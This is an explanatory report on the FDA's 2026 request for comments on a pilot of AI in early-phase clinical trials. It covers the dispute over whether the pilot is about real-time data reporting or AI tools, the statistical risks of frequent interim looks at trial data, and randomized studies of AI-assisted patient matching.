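# The FDA's proposed pilot of AI in early-phase clinical trials and the requests to clarify it

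## The FDA's proposal and who responded

On 29 April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for public comments on a proposed pilot program that would test how artificial intelligence (AI) can improve early-phase clinical trials, the first studies of a new drug in people. Comments were due by 29 June. *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* (Al-Faruque, 2026), published on 1 July in the trade publication Regulatory Focus, reports that industry and academic groups wanted the agency to explain the pilot's purpose, how it would govern the pilot and which measures it would use to judge the results.

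### Sponsors, INDs and the phases of a trial

Every drug trial has a sponsor, who starts the trial and answers to the FDA for it. Under the federal rules on drugs still being tested, eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, a sponsor may be a drug company, a university, a government agency or a single person. Doctors called investigators, rather than the sponsor, usually give the drug to participants at hospitals and clinics, known as sites. A sponsor can hire a contract research organization (CRO) to take over some of its duties, such as designing the study plan, monitoring the work at the sites or preparing documents for the FDA.

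Before anyone receives a new drug, the sponsor must file an investigational new drug application, or IND. It contains the results of animal studies (including what doses did harm), manufacturing information, the plan for each proposed study, any earlier data from people, and the investigators' credentials. The FDA then has 30 days to review it. The agency can let the trial begin or impose a clinical hold, for example because participants would face an unreasonable risk or the application contains too little information to judge the risk. Holds are rare, according to the FDA's patient explainer *Step 3*. More often the agency sends comments on how to improve the trial.

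Trials then run in phases, which the regulations define by purpose. eCFR's *Phases of an investigation* describes Phase 1 as the first use of the drug in people, usually 20 to 80 of them. Researchers raise the dose, watch for side effects, and measure how the body absorbs the drug and breaks it down. The participants may be healthy volunteers, though cancer drugs are normally tested in patients from the start. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works against a particular disease, in at most several hundred people who have it. Phase 3 is large and expensive, and is meant to show whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA's proposal does not define "early-phase", but it discusses only Phase 1 studies and the move from Phase 1 to Phase 2.

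The FDA's explainer gives these rough figures:

| Phase | Participants | Usual length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | About 25–30% |

The percentages are undated, so they are reliable only to an order of magnitude. Multiplied together, they imply that of 100 drugs entering Phase 1, about 70 reach Phase 2, about 23 reach Phase 3, and six or seven complete Phase 3 successfully.

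When a phase ends, the sponsor studies the results and decides whether to keep funding the drug. If so, it writes a new study plan and adds it to the IND. The FDA reviews that plan too. In Phase 1 the agency looks mainly at safety, and from Phase 2 onward it also considers whether the study is good enough to produce usable evidence about the drug's effect.

Both the FDA and the company developing a drug can stop it, for different reasons, and people in the field call both decisions "go/no-go". Suppose a company's cancer drug shrinks tumors in 4 of 20 patients, with tolerable side effects. The FDA may have no safety reason to object to a Phase 2 trial, but the company may still drop the drug because a competitor's drug works in half of patients. A faster FDA review would not help the company make its decision, but better evidence about the 20 patients might help with both decisions.

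### Why the FDA calls the early phases a bottleneck

The FDA described the problem most fully in *Agency unveils real-time trial proofs-of-concept and upcoming pilot program*, a press release of 28 April that announced the request for comments and two trials already set up to report findings to the agency as they arise. One complaint was that the FDA sees data only after sites have sent it to the sponsor and the sponsor has analyzed it. Commissioner Marty Makary said in the release that "key data signals can take years to reach the FDA". Development also generally pauses between phases, because each phase is normally a separate study with its own plan.

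The other part is about judgment, because early trials are small and the sponsor has to pick a dose, and often a type of patient, based on little evidence.

These are separate problems, and calling them a "bottleneck" blurs the distinction a little. By the FDA's percentages, a drug is more likely to get through Phase 1 than through either later phase. If the early phases are a bottleneck, it is because they are slow, or because mistakes made there surface later, when a sponsor has already enrolled hundreds or thousands of people at the wrong dose. The FDA evidently has the second possibility in mind, since it asked respondents how to measure any reduction in late-stage failures due to better early decisions. But neither the press release nor the notice gives figures for the length of the pause between phases or the number of late failures caused by poor early choices. Without those figures,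 it is hard to know how much either remedy could help.

### The notice of 29 April

The FDA's formal proposal, *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026), is a three-page notice in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal. Its docket number is FDA-2026-N-4390. A docket is the public file in which an agency collects the documents and comments on one matter. The agency says it aims to assess how AI can improve the "efficiency, speed, and quality of decision-making" in early-phase trials. Specifically, it hopes to improve trial efficiency, safety monitoring, the choice of dose, and early go/no-go decisions, such as the FDA's own decision on whether a Phase 1 study may proceed. It plans to do this while keeping its existing scientific and regulatory standards.

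The notice also has a list of eight things that AI "may" do:

- improve the recruitment of patients;
- optimize dose escalation, the stepwise raising of the dose from one small group of participants to the next;
- enhance safety monitoring;
- enable adaptive designs, in which the trial changes according to preset rules as results come in;
- support earlier decisions about moving from Phase 1 to Phase 2;
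- improve the assessment of biomarkers, which are measurable signs in the body such as a protein in the blood or a mutation in a tumor;
- improve the use of biomarkers to select patients or sort them into groups;
- validate endpoints, the outcomes by which a trial judges a drug.

Each item gets only a single line, with no example, evidence or ranking. The items also differ greatly in what happens if the AI is wrong. A poor dose-escalation tool could injure someone, while a poor recruitment tool wastes time and may leave out people who should have been in the trial. The definition of AI, which the FDA took from a federal statute, is also broad. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set.

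The FDA pointed to two existing documents for how the AI should behave. One is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body. The other is the FDA's own draft guidance on AI in regulatory decisions about drugs.

The pilot would recruit sponsors running or planning early-phase trials. They would apply through the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, which handles most medicines, the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research, which handles products such as vaccines and gene therapies, or the Oncology Center of Excellence, which coordinates the agency's work on cancer. Mallika Mundkur, the Deputy Chief Medical Officer, would coordinate the pilot from the Office of the Commissioner, which sits above the centers. The FDA's center for medical devices is not on the list, although device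 and software companies build much of the technology involved.

Most of the remaining text consists of 38 questions in two groups. The first group has 16 questions on design, under six headings: scope, selection of participants, forms of collaboration, operational structure, timeline, and the sharing of lessons. For instance, the FDA asked whether the pilot should be limited to particular diseases, which partnerships work best, and how long the pilot should last.

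The second group has 22 questions on evaluation, under seven headings. Some are about how to measure the trials' speed, the quality of go/no-go decisions, participant safety and data integrity. Others are about the AI, including its accuracy, how to detect a decline in its performance over time, and its trustworthiness by NIST's criteria. The last two headings cover comparisons (with past trials or trials run without AI, for example) and outcomes such as trust and ease of use. Trustworthiness has five questions, more than any other heading.

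The FDA left most of the pilot's design open, asking how long it should run, whom to admit and what would count as success. In one way that is to the agency's credit, because it asked before deciding, but it put respondents in an awkward position. The right length and the right measure of success both depend on the goal. A company considering whether to volunteer a trial had no draft plan to assess, only questions that the FDA might later use to write one.

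### What a request for information can and cannot do

The notice is a request for information (RFI), one of the least binding documents a US agency can issue. When an agency writes a binding rule, it generally has to publish a draft, take comments and respond to the significant ones. An RFI carries none of these duties. The FDA does not have to answer the comments, follow them or run the pilot. An RFI also cannot change anyone's legal position, so a sponsor still needs an IND and the FDA can still impose a clinical hold.

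An RFI can build a public record and give outsiders an early chance to influence the agency. The FDA posts electronic comments unchanged, where anyone can read them, including competitors. A respondent who wanted to discuss trade secrets had to file on paper and send two copies, one with the confidential passages blacked out. These rules probably limited how much companies revealed about their own AI systems.

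*FDA's AI in Early Phase Clinical Trials RFI* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, argues that whatever measures and controls the FDA settles on for the pilot could become a de facto template for AI in trials generally, especially once sponsors start citing the pilot's results in meetings with the agency. The firm was offering to draft comments for a fee, so it had a reason to exaggerate the pilot's importance. Still, the argument is plausible, because companies that need an agency's approval tend to copy what that agency accepted last time, even when no rule requires it. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the federal government, also urged its audience to comment.

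The FDA first allowed 30 days for comments, until 29 May. After someone requested more time, the FDA (2026) added another 30 days and moved the deadline to 29 June. The extension became public on 27 May, two days before the original deadline, when some respondents had presumably finished. The Milken Institute (2026), a think tank, dated its letter 29 May, and Premier (2026), a company that sells purchasing and data services to hospitals, announced its comments the same day. ACRO (2026), the Association of Clinical Research Organizations, dated its letter 24 June. The extension also left the FDA less time before July, when it had planned to publish its selection criteria.

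### The respondents and their interests

Almost 240 entities responded, by Al-Faruque's count, and his article covers the comments of three. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA) represents large research-based drug companies, which run many trials and have a lot of confidential information to protect. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO) represents biotechnology companies, many of them small firms with no product on the market, and a delay of a few months can threaten their survival. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy is a research institute at Duke University and does not sell drugs.

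ACRO represents the contract research firms that run trials for sponsors. Its members took part in 7,634 studies in 2025, with 1.4 million patients and volunteers. The FDA's notice describes a pilot that recruits sponsors, so these firms would appear in it only as subcontractors. ACRO wants them admitted as participants in their own right.

FasterCures, the part of the Milken Institute that works on medical research, wrote mainly about hospitals and clinics outside the big academic centers. Premier also emphasized patients whom community health systems serve. FasterCures runs a coalition to bring more trials to such places. The Milken Institute's *Request for Information on AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026) proposes publishing the pilot's lessons through channels that include this coalition and Duke-Margolis. So the nonprofits have something at stake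 too, though much less than the companies do.

The technology firms have the most direct commercial interest. Paradigm Health (2026) describes itself as the sole technology provider for the FDA's two real-time trials. By the time it filed, it had discussed possible pilot trials with more than 20 large drug companies and more than 10 smaller ones. Another respondent, Unlearn, makes "digital twins", which are AI predictions of how each participant would have fared on standard treatment or in the control group. *Our response to the FDA's pilot on AI in early-phase trials* (Unlearn, 2026) recommends a pilot focused on digital twins, a method the company has experience with and an interest in selling.

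None of these respondents opposed the pilot. PhRMA was optimistic about it, BIO called the FDA's use of new technology an important step, and FasterCures and ACRO both praised the agency for starting. The organizations requesting clarification mostly want the pilot to happen, and several hope to take part.

None of the respondents named above is a patient or consumer group, and Al-Faruque doesn't quote one either. He doesn't break down the almost 240 responses by type, so the share from patients' organizations is unclear. Other respondents did raise patients' interests. FasterCures drew on a coalition whose work has involved patients and community organizations, and it asked the FDA to make a patient role in overseeing the AI a condition of joining the pilot. But a think tank's account of what patients need is secondhand evidence, and a trade association's account is weaker evidence than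 a think tank's.

Among its 38 questions, the FDA asked what role patient groups and investigators should play in governing the AI, and how to assess whether participants, among others, trust it. People who enroll in Phase 1 trials have an unusual stake in the answers. They take a drug whose effects in humans nobody yet knows, and the healthy volunteers among them can expect no medical benefit from it. A sponsor gains when a dose decision comes a month sooner, but it matters more to the next volunteer that the decision is right.

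## Real-time reporting or AI: the dispute over the pilot's objective

The FDA described its pilot in two different ways within two days. In its press release of 28 April, the FDA asked for input on "a proposed pilot program for RTCT", or real-time clinical trials, its name for trials that report agreed findings on safety and efficacy to the agency as they arise. The notice it issued the next day is about AI throughout and does not contain the term "real-time". Of the notice's 38 questions, the closest to real-time reporting is about how to measure the time it takes to detect a safety signal and respond to it.

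The FDA continued to mix real-time reporting and AI when describing the pilot. The FDA (2026) titled its 15 May question-and-answer session with industry "Real-Time Clinical Trials RFI", but then described a pilot of AI-enabled technologies. When it extended the comment period, it kept the AI title but asked people to write "RTCT- Response to RFI" in the subject line of their emails.

Outsiders described the pilot differently depending on which FDA document they were using. *FDA Moves Toward Real-Time Clinical Trial Modernization* (2026), posted by the health law firm Hall Render on 12 May, describes a pilot for capturing and reviewing trial data in real time or close to it. The firm's *FDA Issues RFI on AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026), posted a day later, describes a pilot that uses AI to choose patients and doses. Both are fair summaries of what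 the FDA had written. Paradigm Health, which supplies the technology for the FDA's real-time trials, announced a response to the "Real-Time Clinical Trials Initiative RFI", which is not the notice's title.

According to Al-Faruque, the biotechnology trade group BIO told the FDA that it was unclear whether the pilot's primary objective was to advance real-time trials or to promote AI tools more broadly. The objective is indeed unclear from the documents alone.

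### Two aims that can exist apart

A trial can use real-time reporting without AI, and vice versa. Real-time reporting changes when the FDA learns of a result, while AI changes how someone arrives at a prediction, recommendation or decision.

Suppose a sponsor and the FDA agree to treat any liver enzyme reading above eight times the normal limit as a signal. A nurse enters a blood result in the trial's database one afternoon, and the database compares it with the limit and sends a message to the sponsor and the FDA that evening. This is real-time reporting without AI. Under the federal definition the FDA adopted, an AI system builds a model from its inputs by automated analysis, and comparing a result with a fixed limit involves no model.

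Unlearn makes predictions, or digital twins, from information collected at enrollment. A sponsor could give a new drug to 30 people, wait until all have finished, and compare their results with the 30 predictions. The comparison might help the sponsor decide whether Phase 2 is worth the money, but the FDA would still receive the data at the usual time.

In its press release, the FDA linked AI to real-time reporting, writing that improvements in AI and data science give sponsors and sites the opportunity to run trials in real time. Using AI as a means to real-time reporting is reasonable, since much of a hospital record is free text, and software that can find a tumor measurement in a radiologist's paragraph saves someone from copying it out. But the notice's list of possible uses for AI includes recruiting patients and choosing doses, which have little to do with moving data. ACRO also lists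 real-time data flows among the *non-AI* improvements that it says the FDA should assess alongside the AI ones.

Because of this difference, a company deciding whether to apply may fit one document's description of the pilot but not the other's. A sponsor that uses an AI model to choose doses but sends data in the ordinary way fits the notice, while one with a fast data feed and no AI fits the press release.

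### How a result reaches the FDA

Consider one result, a scan in week 8 of a lymphoma trial that shows a participant's tumor has shrunk by half. On the usual route:

1. The radiologist writes the finding in the hospital's records, which people in the field call the source.
2. A coordinator at the hospital copies it into the trial's electronic data capture (EDC) system, the database in which the sponsor collects results from every site.
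3. The sponsor's staff, or a contractor, compare the entry with the source and send the hospital queries about anything odd or missing.
4. The sponsor combines the results from all sites, closes the database to further changes and analyzes it.
5. The sponsor sends its analysis to the FDA, typically after the phase has ended.

Commissioner Marty Makary complained that sponsors enter the same data by hand in multiple systems and package it all again at the end of every phase, a process he called "tedious" (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA announces efforts to advance real-time clinical trials*).

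Federal rules already require a sponsor to tell the FDA within 15 days about a side effect that is serious, unexpected and plausibly due to the drug, and within 7 days if it is fatal or life-threatening. Makary's complaint that key signals can take years to reach the agency therefore fits evidence that the drug works and side effects that are mild or expected, but not a sudden death that the drug may have caused.

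A real-time trial starts with a meeting where the FDA and the sponsor agree on which findings count as signals. Clinical Research News' *FDA Piloting Real-Time Review of Clinical Trial Data From AstraZeneca, Amgen* (2026) describes how Paradigm Health's platform, Study Conduct, takes data directly from electronic health records and other sources, including free text, and uses an algorithm to check the data against the agreed criteria. The platform then sends the relevant findings, and little else, to the sponsor and the FDA at the same time. In the lymphoma example, it would find the new tumor size, compare it with the agreed definition of a response, and report that a participant had met it.

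According to ACRO, the message is in JSON, a plain-text format that programs use to exchange data, and the FDA has specified a window of 24 hours between capturing the data and sending the signal. "Real time" therefore means within about a day.

The FDA doesn't receive the patient's full record. Jeremy Walsh, its chief AI officer at the time, presented this as more than a privacy measure. In remarks that Eglovitch quotes, he said the agency is "overloaded with data" and asked whether it could decide from signals alone. Doing so would be a bigger change than getting data faster. A message that a participant has met the definition of a response leaves out how ill the person was to begin with and what other treatment they had, which a reviewer who finds the signal surprising will want to know.

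### TRAVERSE and STREAM-SCLC

Two cancer trials are testing the method. AstraZeneca's TRAVERSE is a Phase 2 trial in people with previously untreated mantle cell lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system's B cells. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas and the University of Pennsylvania are taking part. Amgen's STREAM-SCLC is a Phase 1b trial in people with limited-stage small cell lung cancer.

By the end of April the FDA had received and validated signals from TRAVERSE through Paradigm's platform, while Amgen was still choosing its sites. The agency concluded that this showed the technical framework was feasible, a modest claim that seems right. It didn't publish how many signals arrived, how long they took or how many were wrong, and it gave no example of a decision that anyone had made sooner.

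Kent Thoelke, Paradigm's chief executive, told AJMC (2026) in August that the company had been running real-time trials with both drug companies since December. But Amgen had yet to select its trial sites in April, so it could hardly have been reporting on patients there that early. Paradigm's own announcement, as carried by Clinical Leader (2026), also conflicts with his date, since it places the company's close work with the FDA on the reporting protocols in early 2026. Thoelke may have been counting the preparations.

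As evidence for the platform's underlying methods, Paradigm Health points to a trial at four community cancer practices that studied reactions to infusions of an already approved multiple myeloma drug. Researchers found that software for capturing data at the source could transfer a large volume of high-quality data and reduce the time spent cleaning it. These findings are relevant to steps 2 and 3 of the usual route. However, this was an easier case than an early-phase trial, because doctors already know a good deal about an approved drug's side effects. The account also comes from the company selling the software.

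Amgen's chief medical officer, Paul Burton, told the trade editor Schell in *3 Views From Inside FDA's RTCT Pilot* that the company's primary objective was to learn whether a trial built into patients' routine care can work credibly, with less burden on patients and sites. This aim differs somewhat from testing AI or speeding up reporting, though the same software may help with it. In the same article, Emma Meagher, who oversees clinical research at the University of Pennsylvania's medical school, declined to promise gains in efficiency, saying it was too early to tell because setting up the system takes time and staff have to learn it.

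Five months later, in *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup*, a November survey of federal initiatives, Schell wrote that whether real-time reporting will meaningfully shorten development "remains to be demonstrated".

### Which data count as real-time

BIO asked the FDA to clarify which data real-time access would cover. Al-Faruque reports that the group named three possibilities, which differ in how much the data has been checked. Less-checked data could still contain mistakes, such as a coordinator entering a participant's liver enzyme reading as 41 when it was 410, far above normal.

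| Data the FDA might see | Checks so far | What happens to the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Raw electronic health records | None for the trial's purposes | 410 appears at once, with no word yet on whether the laboratory spoiled the sample |
| Uncleaned data from the EDC system | None after the coordinator's entry | 41 appears, and no signal goes out |
| Datasets that the sponsor releases after verification | The sponsor has compared entries with the source and resolved its queries | 410 appears, with the mistake corrected, perhaps weeks later |

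Reporting data faster can produce false alarms, and a typing error can hide a real problem. In *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development* (2026), Mark Tobolowsky and James Valentine, who advise companies on dealing with the FDA, write that they have seen many cases in which raw data "simply did not tell the most accurate story". Sometimes the cause was an error in data collection, and sometimes an event that nobody had recorded at first had affected the outcome. A hospital stay, for example, can look like a safety signal until someone reads the notes and finds that it was for a long-planned knee operation.

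ACRO wrote that the FDA seems at times to use "EHR" (electronic health record) and "EDC" interchangeably. Companies can't legally open a patient's health record without the patient's explicit authorization, whereas the EDC system belongs to the trial. ACRO asked the agency to replace "EHR" with "EDC system". But Paradigm's platform takes data directly from health records, so ACRO's wording wouldn't fit the FDA's own demonstration. If the FDA means the pilot to work like TRAVERSE, it needs to say so, because participants would have to authorize that use of their records.

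The FDA had said that it didn't expect to require data on individual patients and would work with predefined signals. BIO asked it to keep to that approach, which would help with privacy and with companies' worries about proprietary data. Using signals doesn't answer BIO's question, though, because the platform has to compute each signal from some data, and any errors in the data carry over. A message that someone has crossed the liver limit looks the same to a reviewer whether or not anyone has checked the number behind it. One fix would be to send the signal at once, label it as unverified, and confirm or correct it later. That would keep most of the speed but allow some false alarms.

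### Would earlier signals speed up development?

The FDA makes three claims for real-time trials, each partly true: slow reporting delays decisions, earlier signals would shorten the delay, and a shorter delay would bring drugs to patients sooner without making trials less safe.

**Slow reporting delays decisions.** Makary says that 45% of development time between the start of Phase 1 and the final application to the FDA is "dead time", up from 25% and later 35%. Xtalks' *FDA Launches Real-Time Clinical Trials Pilot to Cut Drug Development Timelines* (2026) reports the claim without a source for the numbers. By Makary's description, waiting for the FDA to see data is only part of the dead time, which also includes paperwork and other tasks.

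ACRO lists the work that often stalls a drug between Phase 1 and Phase 2: finishing the new study plan, scheduling visits and tests, opening sites, preparing to recruit, and preparing and reviewing the regulatory documents. Real-time reporting could help with the last of these. If, for example, the pause lasts six months and regulatory work takes up one of them, even an instant FDA review would leave five months, unless the sponsor did the other work earlier. A sponsor can start that work early without real-time reporting, if it is willing to risk wasting the effort should the drug fail.

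Earlier signals shorten only some of the delay. For safety problems, ACRO divides the time into steps: the event, its entry in the records, coding (translating "felt queasy" into a standard medical term), review, and action. It expects AI to speed up the coding and the route to review, but to have little effect on the time between the event and its entry in the records. For example, if a participant gets a rash on Friday and first mentions it at a visit two weeks later, software can't remove that two-week delay.

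The last steps depend on people, which was Janet Woodcock's main objection in Potter's *FDA's Real-Time Clinical Trials Initiative Takes Shape* (2026). Woodcock, who spent 30 years at the FDA and once led its drug center, said that thousands of trials are under way but the agency has only hundreds of reviewers, who are already stretched. Receiving a signal within 24 hours saves little time if nobody reads it for three weeks. Xtalks notes that the agency also laid off scientific reviewers under Makary. Woodcock was giving an opinion and offered no count of reviewers' hours, but she had done the job herself.

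A small pilot could easily miss this problem. With two trials, or even twenty, the FDA can assign people to watch the signals closely, and the results will look good. The shortage would appear only when hundreds of trials reported this way.

Sponsors would also have to change how they prepare data. Many now get it in order for scheduled reviews, but Renita Hite of Novotech, a contract research firm, told Potter that under the new model they would need accurate and complete signals much earlier and more or less continuously. Some of the FDA's time savings would depend on extra work by companies and hospitals.

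Shorter delays speed development safely. Walsh told reporters that the plan could take "months, if not years" off development, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI* (2026). The FDA reasoned that seeing results as they come in could minimize or eliminate the pause between phases, making trials "continuous".

But the pause between phases lets the sponsor decide whether to go on, and it gives slow side effects time to appear. Suppose a company starts Phase 2 the day after its last Phase 1 participant finishes four weeks of treatment, and the drug damages nerves in the third month. By the time anyone notices, 60 new patients may be taking it. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *FDA Makes Moves to Modernize Drug Development Clinical Trial Paradigm*, therefore lists longer patient monitoring among the things real-time trials may require. Longer follow-up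 might then use up some of the time saved between the phases.

Tobolowsky and Valentine defend the formal meetings between sponsors and the FDA, another supposed source of delay. Walsh had suggested that the agency might eventually need fewer of them, but Tobolowsky and Valentine reply that they have often seen the FDA react badly to data and then change its mind after a conversation. They help clients through such meetings for a living, so they have a reason to value the meetings. Still, a stream of signals gives a sponsor no chance to explain an odd result, and odd results are common in rare diseases, where they do most of their work.

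Some trial designs can also remove the pause without a live feed to the FDA. Woodcock thinks seamless Bayesian designs would shorten development times more than continuous visibility for the regulator would. In a seamless design, one study plan covers two phases, and the trial moves from one to the next by rules that the sponsor and the FDA agreed on beforehand. In a Bayesian design, statisticians keep updating the probability that the drug works as results come in.

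Woodcock sees a use for real-time reporting "in special circumstances", which Potter describes as a fairly small number of high-risk studies. A first test in people of a drug that might cause sudden, severe reactions seems to qualify, since a reviewer might act on a day's notice. A program limited to such studies would be much narrower than the one Makary described, whose ultimate goal was continuous trials across all phases.

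### The problem of repeated looks

Frequent access to results also creates a statistical problem. Suppose a drug has no effect, and a sponsor compares treated patients with a control group using the customary 5% threshold. A single test gives a false positive in 5% of such trials. If the sponsor instead tests the data at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first positive result, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. With ten tests, it is about 19%.

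If each look used new patients, each would have a 0.95 chance of avoiding a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm in *k* looks would be 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is 23% for five looks and 40% for ten. The true figures are lower because each look includes all the patients from earlier looks, so the results tend to agree. (With evenly spaced looks, the correlation between look *i* and a later look *j* is √(*i*/*j*), or 0.71 for the first two and 0.95 for the ninth and tenth.) Each additional look adds less risk than the one before, but the total risk keeps rising with every look.

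Statisticians have had a remedy for decades. Before the trial starts, the sponsor fixes the number of looks and sets a stricter threshold for each, so that the total risk stays at 5%. The last column below shows the threshold when it is the same at every look.

| Looks | False-alarm risk with new patients each time | Actual risk on accumulating data | Threshold per look that keeps the total at 5% |
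|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% | 1.1% |

Another common scheme sets an extremely strict threshold for stopping early and relaxes it later. With five looks, the trial stops at the first only for a result that chance would produce about once in 200,000 times, and the threshold at the last is about 4%. This addresses the common worry that early results rest on few patients and often fade.

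If the FDA watched tumor responses in real time but waited until the planned end of the trial to act, the false-positive rate would stay at 5%. But Makary suggested that the agency might make decisions before a trial concludes, which could raise that rate. Tobolowsky and Valentine point out this risk and the opposite one, that a good drug could be rejected because its early results were poor by chance. They also ask whether the FDA would keep to the trial's own statistical plan. Its reviewers often run additional analyses on finished trials, and doing so during a trial would add further unplanned looks at the data.

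The FDA's practice of agreeing on signals in advance prevents reviewers from searching through every measurement for something alarming. It doesn't limit how often they look or specify how strong a result must be at each point, so the agreement would have to cover those as well.

Many early-phase trials have no control group and no test at the 5% significance level, but chance results can still mislead people. Suppose that 10% of patients with a certain lung cancer go into the hospital in any given month, whatever treatment they receive. The chance that at least two of the first five participants will do so in their first month is about 8%. Across ten such trials, a reviewer will more likely than not see this happen at least once. Without a rule agreed beforehand, the reviewer would find it hard not to act.

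In larger trials, an independent data monitoring committee, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians, usually reviews the data before the trial ends. In a blinded trial, patients and investigators don't know who is getting the drug, and the sponsor generally doesn't either, but the committee does. It meets at planned times, applies the stopping rules, and can recommend ending the trial because the drug is harmful or has no realistic chance of success. Woodcock argues in Potter that the committee can interpret a side effect because it can see which treatment the patient had. An FDA reviewer receiving blinded signals can't interpret the side effect because the treatment is hidden.

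Tobolowsky and Valentine ask how the FDA, if it sees unblinded results, could discuss a signal with a sponsor that has to remain blinded. Even a phone call expressing concern would reveal something about the results. They also ask what happens if the trial's independent committee recommends one thing and the FDA concludes another. The simplest arrangement might be for the agency to receive the committee's findings when the committee does, and only urgent safety signals at other times. ACRO suggests that where the FDA may make decisions before a trial ends, the pilot should test ways for a third party to assess and validate the signals. Small Phase 1 trials often have no independent committee, so FDA review might add more there than in a large trial that already has one.

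### Separate talks and the regulatory gap

Both big trade groups wanted the FDA to discuss real-time reporting and AI separately, but they disagreed about which one the pilot was for, probably because the three-page notice was unclear. PhRMA, which represents large drug companies, treated the notice as a proposal about AI. According to Al-Faruque, it asked the agency to clarify how real-time trials fit in and to hold separate talks about them. BIO leaned toward real-time reporting as the objective. It called AI "one potential pathway" to real-time data sharing, asked the FDA to consider alternatives that might serve the program's core objective, and said that the wider uses of AI in trials deserved their own discussion with industry, patient groups and academics. It also proposed a public workshop on the merits of the different approaches.

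The FDA could test AI and real-time reporting in one program, provided that some trials used only the AI and others only a live data feed to the agency. If a trial used both an AI model for choosing doses and a live feed, and reached Phase 2 two months early, nobody could tell which had helped. One argument for keeping the subjects together is that the FDA's two demonstration trials already use software to extract and evaluate data as well as to send it. Another is that separate consultations would take time, which the small companies in BIO's membership can least spare. ACRO was content to treat the AI pilot as one piece of the larger real-time initiative.

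The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy raised a more basic question about which regulatory gap the FDA is trying to close, and cautioned that not every decision benefits from speed. The FDA's documents suggest at least three possible gaps. The agency may be learning of results too late, which is the problem described in the press release. Sponsors and reviewers may be making early decisions on too little evidence, which is closer to the problem described in the notice. Or the FDA may have too little experience judging AI-generated evidence, which only a regulator can fix.

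Each objective would call for different trials. To find out whether late data is a real obstacle, the FDA would want studies like TRAVERSE, with several sites and results that normally arrive slowly. To improve early decisions, it would need trials in which the dose is hard to choose and an AI model might improve the choice, and a live feed would be optional. To gain experience with AI, the agency might do best to recruit several sponsors that use similar tools for the same task, so that its reviewers could compare them.

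## What AI could do in an early-phase trial

Most of the eight uses for AI on the FDA's list serve one of four purposes: finding patients, choosing doses, watching for harm, or deciding whether to continue.

| Job | What goes in | What the model computes | What comes out | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and screening patients | Health records and the trial's entry criteria | How well each patient fits | A ranked list with reasons | Doctors and site staff, who check the match and approach the patient |
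| Choosing doses | Each participant's dose and any severe side effects | The risk at every dose | A recommended dose for the next participants | The investigators and the sponsor |
| Watching for safety problems | Laboratory results, vital signs, doctors' notes | Whether harm is more frequent than expected | An alert | The investigator and the sponsor's medical staff |
| Supporting go/no-go decisions | Early results and data on past patients | How participants would have fared without the drug | An estimate of the drug's effect | The sponsor, and sometimes the FDA |

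### Finding and screening patients

Matching patients to trials by hand is slow, because someone has to compare each patient's record with the entry criteria of every trial. Language models can do much of that reading. TrialGPT 2.0, a system from the US National Library of Medicine, takes a patient summary, a list of available trials and a hospital policy, such as a preference for trials of treatments over trials of diagnostic tests. It ranks the trials, gives the evidence for and against each match, and lists any information missing from the record.

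Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching*, ran the system alongside the normal work of a tumor board, a group of specialists who discuss difficult cancer cases, at the University of Illinois. From February to July 2026 the board reviewed 27 patients. Its usual search found a trial worth recommending for 11 of them, and adding the system's suggestions raised that to 21. The board recommended 45 of the 339 trials the system proposed, and judged that patients could join another 282 but had no good reason to. In a separate experiment on 100 past cases, the system cut the time clinicians spent deciding on nine trials from 130 seconds per patient to 58.

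The tumor board result partly reflects the benefit of searching twice, since a second human searcher might also have found trials that the first one missed. Fang and colleagues also didn't measure whether anyone enrolled. Two randomized trials measured enrollment, and their results differed.

At the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, AI models read scan reports to find patients whose cancer was getting worse and who would probably need a new treatment. The system then emailed each patient's oncologist a list of trials that matched the tumor's genetics. *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* (Mazor, Farhat and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of 20,707 randomized patients, 2.20% of the email group and 2.03% of the control group enrolled in a trial, a difference that chance could easily explain. Enrollment was also similar among the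 2,127 patients whom the models flagged as ready for a trial, at 18.1% with emails and 18.5% without. This comparison matters because most patients never triggered an email, which might have hidden an effect in the full group. The researchers also counted consultations with the hospital's Phase 1 program, the closest measure of early-phase recruitment in any of these studies. The rates were 0.60% with emails and 0.46% without, a difference that could also be due to chance.

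The other randomized trial, published in JAMA in February 2025, had a better result. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*, researchers split 4,476 patients between AI-assisted screening and screening by staff. Over the same period, AI-assisted screening found 458 eligible patients and led to 35 enrollments, compared with 284 and 19 for staff screening. In each group, about 7% of eligible patients enrolled, so the gain came from reviewing more charts. Three of the researchers hold equity in the AI company AIwithCare. The trial they were recruiting for aimed to get heart failure patients onto the best existing therapy, which is much easier to offer someone than a drug nobody has taken before.

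The two results probably differ because Mass General Brigham staff telephoned every eligible patient after the match, while the Dana-Farber emails left the next step to a busy oncologist. *From matching to facilitation* argues that matching accuracy is no longer the main obstacle to enrollment. It notes that fewer than 5% of adult cancer patients join trials, a figure that has barely changed in two decades.

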